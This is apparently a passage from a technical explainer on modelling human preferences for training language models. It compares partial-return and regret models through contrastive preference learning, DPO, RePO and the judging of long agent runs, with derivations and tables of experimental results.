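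The discount factor is also arbitrary if g is a reward, because one-step comparisons based on partial return are the same for every γ.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Knox and colleagues argue that this is only a way of searching for a good response. The learned score arrives with the last token, and the user takes no part until the response is complete, so planning over tokens does not account for later turns in the conversation.

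The argument shows that the usual training procedure is consistent if raters judge by regret, but the human evidence for regret comes from driving games. Knox and colleagues also point out that the procedure works well despite two assumptions that seem unjustified under partial return. However, it might work well simply because a good answer to the current message is usually also good for the rest of the conversation.

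The argument requires only that raters correctly take later turns into account, not that they judge by regret. Both responses start from the same prompt, so raters who judge by bootstrapped return and expect the best possible continuation give the same answers as raters who judge by regret.

There is some reason to doubt that they do. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters who see only the next response favor complete but presumptuous answers, because they can't easily tell how useful a clarifying question will be. This is one of the more serious objections to the argument, which Knox also coauthored.

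Zhang and her or his colleagues' remedy is to extend the comparison by one exchange.

The program simulates several users who each meant something different by the same question. Each user answers the model's clarifying question, the model responds again, and the label depends on how many users got the answer they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't ask clarifying questions needlessly.

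Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on such labels. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, were 4% to 5% higher than with standard labels. The result shows that including the next exchange helps, but it doesn't show how real raters treat clarifying questions, because every user and label was simulated. If the suspicion is right, though, ordinary labels contain only part of the advantage, and a model that maximizes g is short-sighted whatever we call g.

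Interpreting g as an advantage also limits what developers can do with it. Suppose the fitted scores for all replies to one follow-up message are 5 too high. Comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal this error, which is harmless if the scores are only used to rank replies to that message. But a model that maximized its total score over several turns would gain 5 by steering the user toward that message. Knox and colleagues suggest that developers who want a reward for whole conversations fit it with the regret model, although regret is hard to compute in such complex tasks.

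### Contrastive preference learning

A program can avoid that calculation by learning a policy directly from the comparisons. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives such a method from the regret model. The method assumes entropy-regularized control, in which the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step the agent receives r(s, a) − α · log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and α sets the weight of the bonus.

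1. In each state, the best policy maximizes Σ π(a|s) · [Q*(s, a) − α · log π(a|s)]. This is the same kind of problem as the one that produced the Boltzmann rule, so π*(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α).
2. The maximum is V*(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/α). Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one, which gives π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/α).
3. Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α · log π*(a|s).
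4. In the regret model, a segment's score is the sum of its advantages. Substituting the third line gives, without discounting,

P(A ≻ B) = logistic(α · Σ log π*(a|s) over A − α · Σ log π*(a|s) over B).

If two actions have values of −3 and −5 and α is 1, the policy takes them 88% and 12% of the time, and their advantages are −0.13 and −2.13. The best action no longer has an advantage of zero, because the objective rewards some randomness, but the advantages still differ by 2.

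Training adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict the raters' answers, without a reward function, value function or reinforcement learning. An agent that treats estimated advantages as rewards can run in loops because of an arbitrary constant in those estimates. This method avoids that problem because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, and adding a constant to every advantage would change their sum.

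Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the optimal policy given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. Limited data can leave the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three actions, and raters compare only the first two and split evenly. A policy that takes each of those two half the time fits the answers perfectly, but so does one that takes each of them 10% of the time and the untested third action 80%. Hejna and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the rejected segment in the loss, which favors policies that stay close to the recorded behavior. Raheja and Pochhi describe a related result for language models: methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need data covering the responses that any policy might give, while reinforcement learning with fresh responses needs to cover only those of the best policy.

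The 2023 experiments mostly used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The main baseline fitted a reward as if raters judged by partial return, then applied reinforcement learning. With few comparisons per segment, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact measurements, and about equally well on most tasks when it received images. It trained 1.6 times as fast on images and used less than a quarter as many parameters. A program generated the preferences from regret, which is how contrastive preference learning assumes raters judge.

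A smaller test used human answers from Kim and colleagues' work on the Preference Transformer, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset.

| Dataset | Standard reward, then reinforcement learning | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
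| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The method clearly won on one dataset and clearly lost on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it lost because a single person had answered using rules planned in advance, and those rules may not follow regret. Because there were so few answers, they also had to modify the method by first training a model to predict preferences between whole segments and then using it to label more pairs. The mixed results are weak evidence about which score the person used.

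### Direct preference optimization as the one-step case

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced earlier in 2023, also trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO follows from the regret model when both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

The derivation replaces the bonus for randomness with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, the model as it was before this training. For a single response, the objective is r(x, y) − α · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The same steps as before give

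r(x, y) − V*(x) = α · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The left side is the advantage of the response, because Q* equals the reward when nothing follows. V*(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the difference in scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = logistic(α · log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − α · log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

Suppose training multiplies the probability of the chosen response by 1.5 and that of the rejected response by 0.5. With α at 1, the odds of raters choosing the first response over the second are 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the formula predicts that they choose it 75% of the time. Starting from partial return gives the same formula, and "Direct Preference Optimization" derives it that way.

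The two scores also agree when each token counts as an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the text so far as the state. They show that the model's implicit score for a token is

α · log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s′ is the text with the new token added. This is the token's advantage under the penalized objective. Over a whole response, the values cancel except at the start and end. The prompt's value is the same for both responses, and Rafailov and colleagues assume that nothing of value follows the end. The sum of advantages therefore predicts the same preference as the sum of rewards.

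When the conversation ends with the response, language models meet all three conditions under which partial return and regret agree: a shared start, segments that run to the end, and deterministic outcomes, since adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. The two scores conflict when the conversation continues, because the value at the end of the response is then no longer zero.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO is equivalent to standard RLHF only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. This may not happen when the reference model strongly favors the other response. For example, if the reference model makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, and the better one's reward is 2 higher, then with α = 1 the optimal policy still makes the worse response 13.5 times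 as likely.

The example shows the danger of a poor reference model, but the derivation of DPO does not need the extra condition. The formula uses only the change from the reference model, and that change correctly favors the better response. The problem comes from the penalty, which both methods share, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that standard RLHF also ends up favoring the worse response in such a case.

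### RePO and regret based on the model's own behavior

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* introduced regret-based preference optimization (RePO) in June 2026. RePO builds on Cho and colleagues' definition of regret, which depends on the agent's actual policy, and applies it to language models. For two complete responses to the same prompt, Knox and colleagues' definition of regret would give the same loss as DPO.

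RePO's score for each step of a response has two parts:

score = α · log[π*(o|q)/π_ref(o|q)] − α · D,

where *q* is the text so far and *o* is the next piece of it. The first part is the same as in DPO. D measures how far the later choices of the model that wrote the response are likely to depart from those of the optimal policy. A promising step therefore scores lower if its writer tends to continue badly.

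Calculating D exactly would require generating many continuations from every step. RePO instead uses the rest of the recorded response as a single sample and compares the probabilities that the trained model and the writer give to its tokens. If the writer's probabilities aren't available, a simpler version, RePO_det, assumes the writer would always have produced that text.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used about 16,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-5-mini for general conversation, and more than 60,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution for mathematics. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from responses labeled individually as good or bad and doesn't assume that raters judge by regret. Arena-Hard measures how often a judging model prefers the trained model's responses, and the last two columns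 give the percentage of math problems solved.

| Model size | Method | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | DPO | 23.4 | 77.3 | 53.4 |
| 1.7 billion | KTO | 30.4 | 79.7 | 54.4 |
| 1.7 billion | RePO | 27.1 | 80.5 | 54.5 |
| 4 billion | DPO | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| 4 billion | KTO | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| 4 billion | RePO | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every comparison, but KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard at both model sizes and on both math tests with the larger model. RePO's advantage over DPO is therefore weak evidence that regret is the right score, since KTO did about as well without assuming it.

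The math comparison also favored RePO. The researchers searched for good training settings only for RePO and its simpler version. Both ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. In another experiment in the same paper, DPO with the larger model solved 63.7% of the MATH problems, rather than the 56.7% in this comparison, which removes most of RePO's lead.

A further experiment tested whether RePO already favors finished solutions. The researchers cut 16 to 80 tokens from the end of correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete version was preferred. With about 30,000 such pairs, DPO's score on GSM8K rose by 5.2 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, while RePO's changed by less than half a point. The researchers conclude that RePO has this preference built in, as people do. However, people supplied none of the labels, so the experiments test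 a training method rather than a theory of how people judge.

### Comparing long agent runs

A language-model agent may edit files, search the web and run programs for hundreds of steps before it finishes a task. Comparisons of such runs can violate any of the conditions under which partial return and regret agree. A rater may see only part of a run, the parts being compared may start in different situations, and the same command may not always have the same result.

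Random results matter even when a rater sees two complete runs of the same task. Suppose an agent has to change a company's database. If it makes a backup first, its total reward is 9. If it skips the backup, it has an 80% chance of a total reward of 10 and a 20% chance of destroying data, for a total of −40. Skipping the backup averages 0, so its regret is 9.

| Run compared with the careful one | Preferred to the careful run, by partial return | Preferred to the careful run, by regret |
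|---|---|---|
| Skips the backup, nothing goes wrong | 73% | 0.01% |
| Skips the backup, destroys data | Almost never | 0.01% |

If raters judge by partial return and see lucky and unlucky runs as often as they occur, they prefer skipping the backup in 58% of comparisons. Hejna and colleagues describe a multi-step version of DPO that scores a run using only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. If the runs differ only in the backup decision, this method scores skipping the backup higher, although skipping loses 9 on average. If raters judged by regret instead, the method would learn to make the backup. A reward model that takes the outcome as input can score lucky and unlucky runs separately, and reinforcement learning can then average over them.

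When a run stops early, the rater's expectations about what happens next also matter. Two agents may both fail to fix a bug in 20 steps, even though one has found its cause. Partial return treats them as equal if only the finished repair earns a reward. Regret and bootstrapped return can both favor the agent that found the cause, but they may disagree if that agent also started from a more advanced state. A project can avoid this disagreement by saving the computer's state and letting the agent continue from it in two different ways.

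Automatic labels for single steps, like human answers, can reflect value when they are meant to reflect reward. The RePO paper discusses a practice, popularized by Math-Shepherd, in which a program completes a solution several times from an intermediate step and labels the step by how often the final answer is right. This label estimates the value of the position. Suppose a slow solution has five steps labeled 0.6 each, while a direct one has two steps labeled 0.8 and 1.0. Adding up the labels as rewards gives the slow solution 3.0 and the direct one 1.8. Rewarding the change in the label from one step to the next avoids this incentive to take extra steps.

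There is little direct evidence about how people compare an agent's work over hundreds of steps. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models. The human tests of regret used short routes in grid games, and Assmus and colleagues tested their score only with computed preferences, so neither shows which score people use for work that long.

Agents that work on a computer would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could stop runs partway, resume each one many times from where it stopped, and measure how often it succeeds. They could then show raters pairs of unfinished runs that have earned the same reward so far but differ in their chance of success. Raters who judge by partial return would split evenly on these pairs. To separate regret from bootstrapped return, they would also need pairs that start from points with different chances of success.
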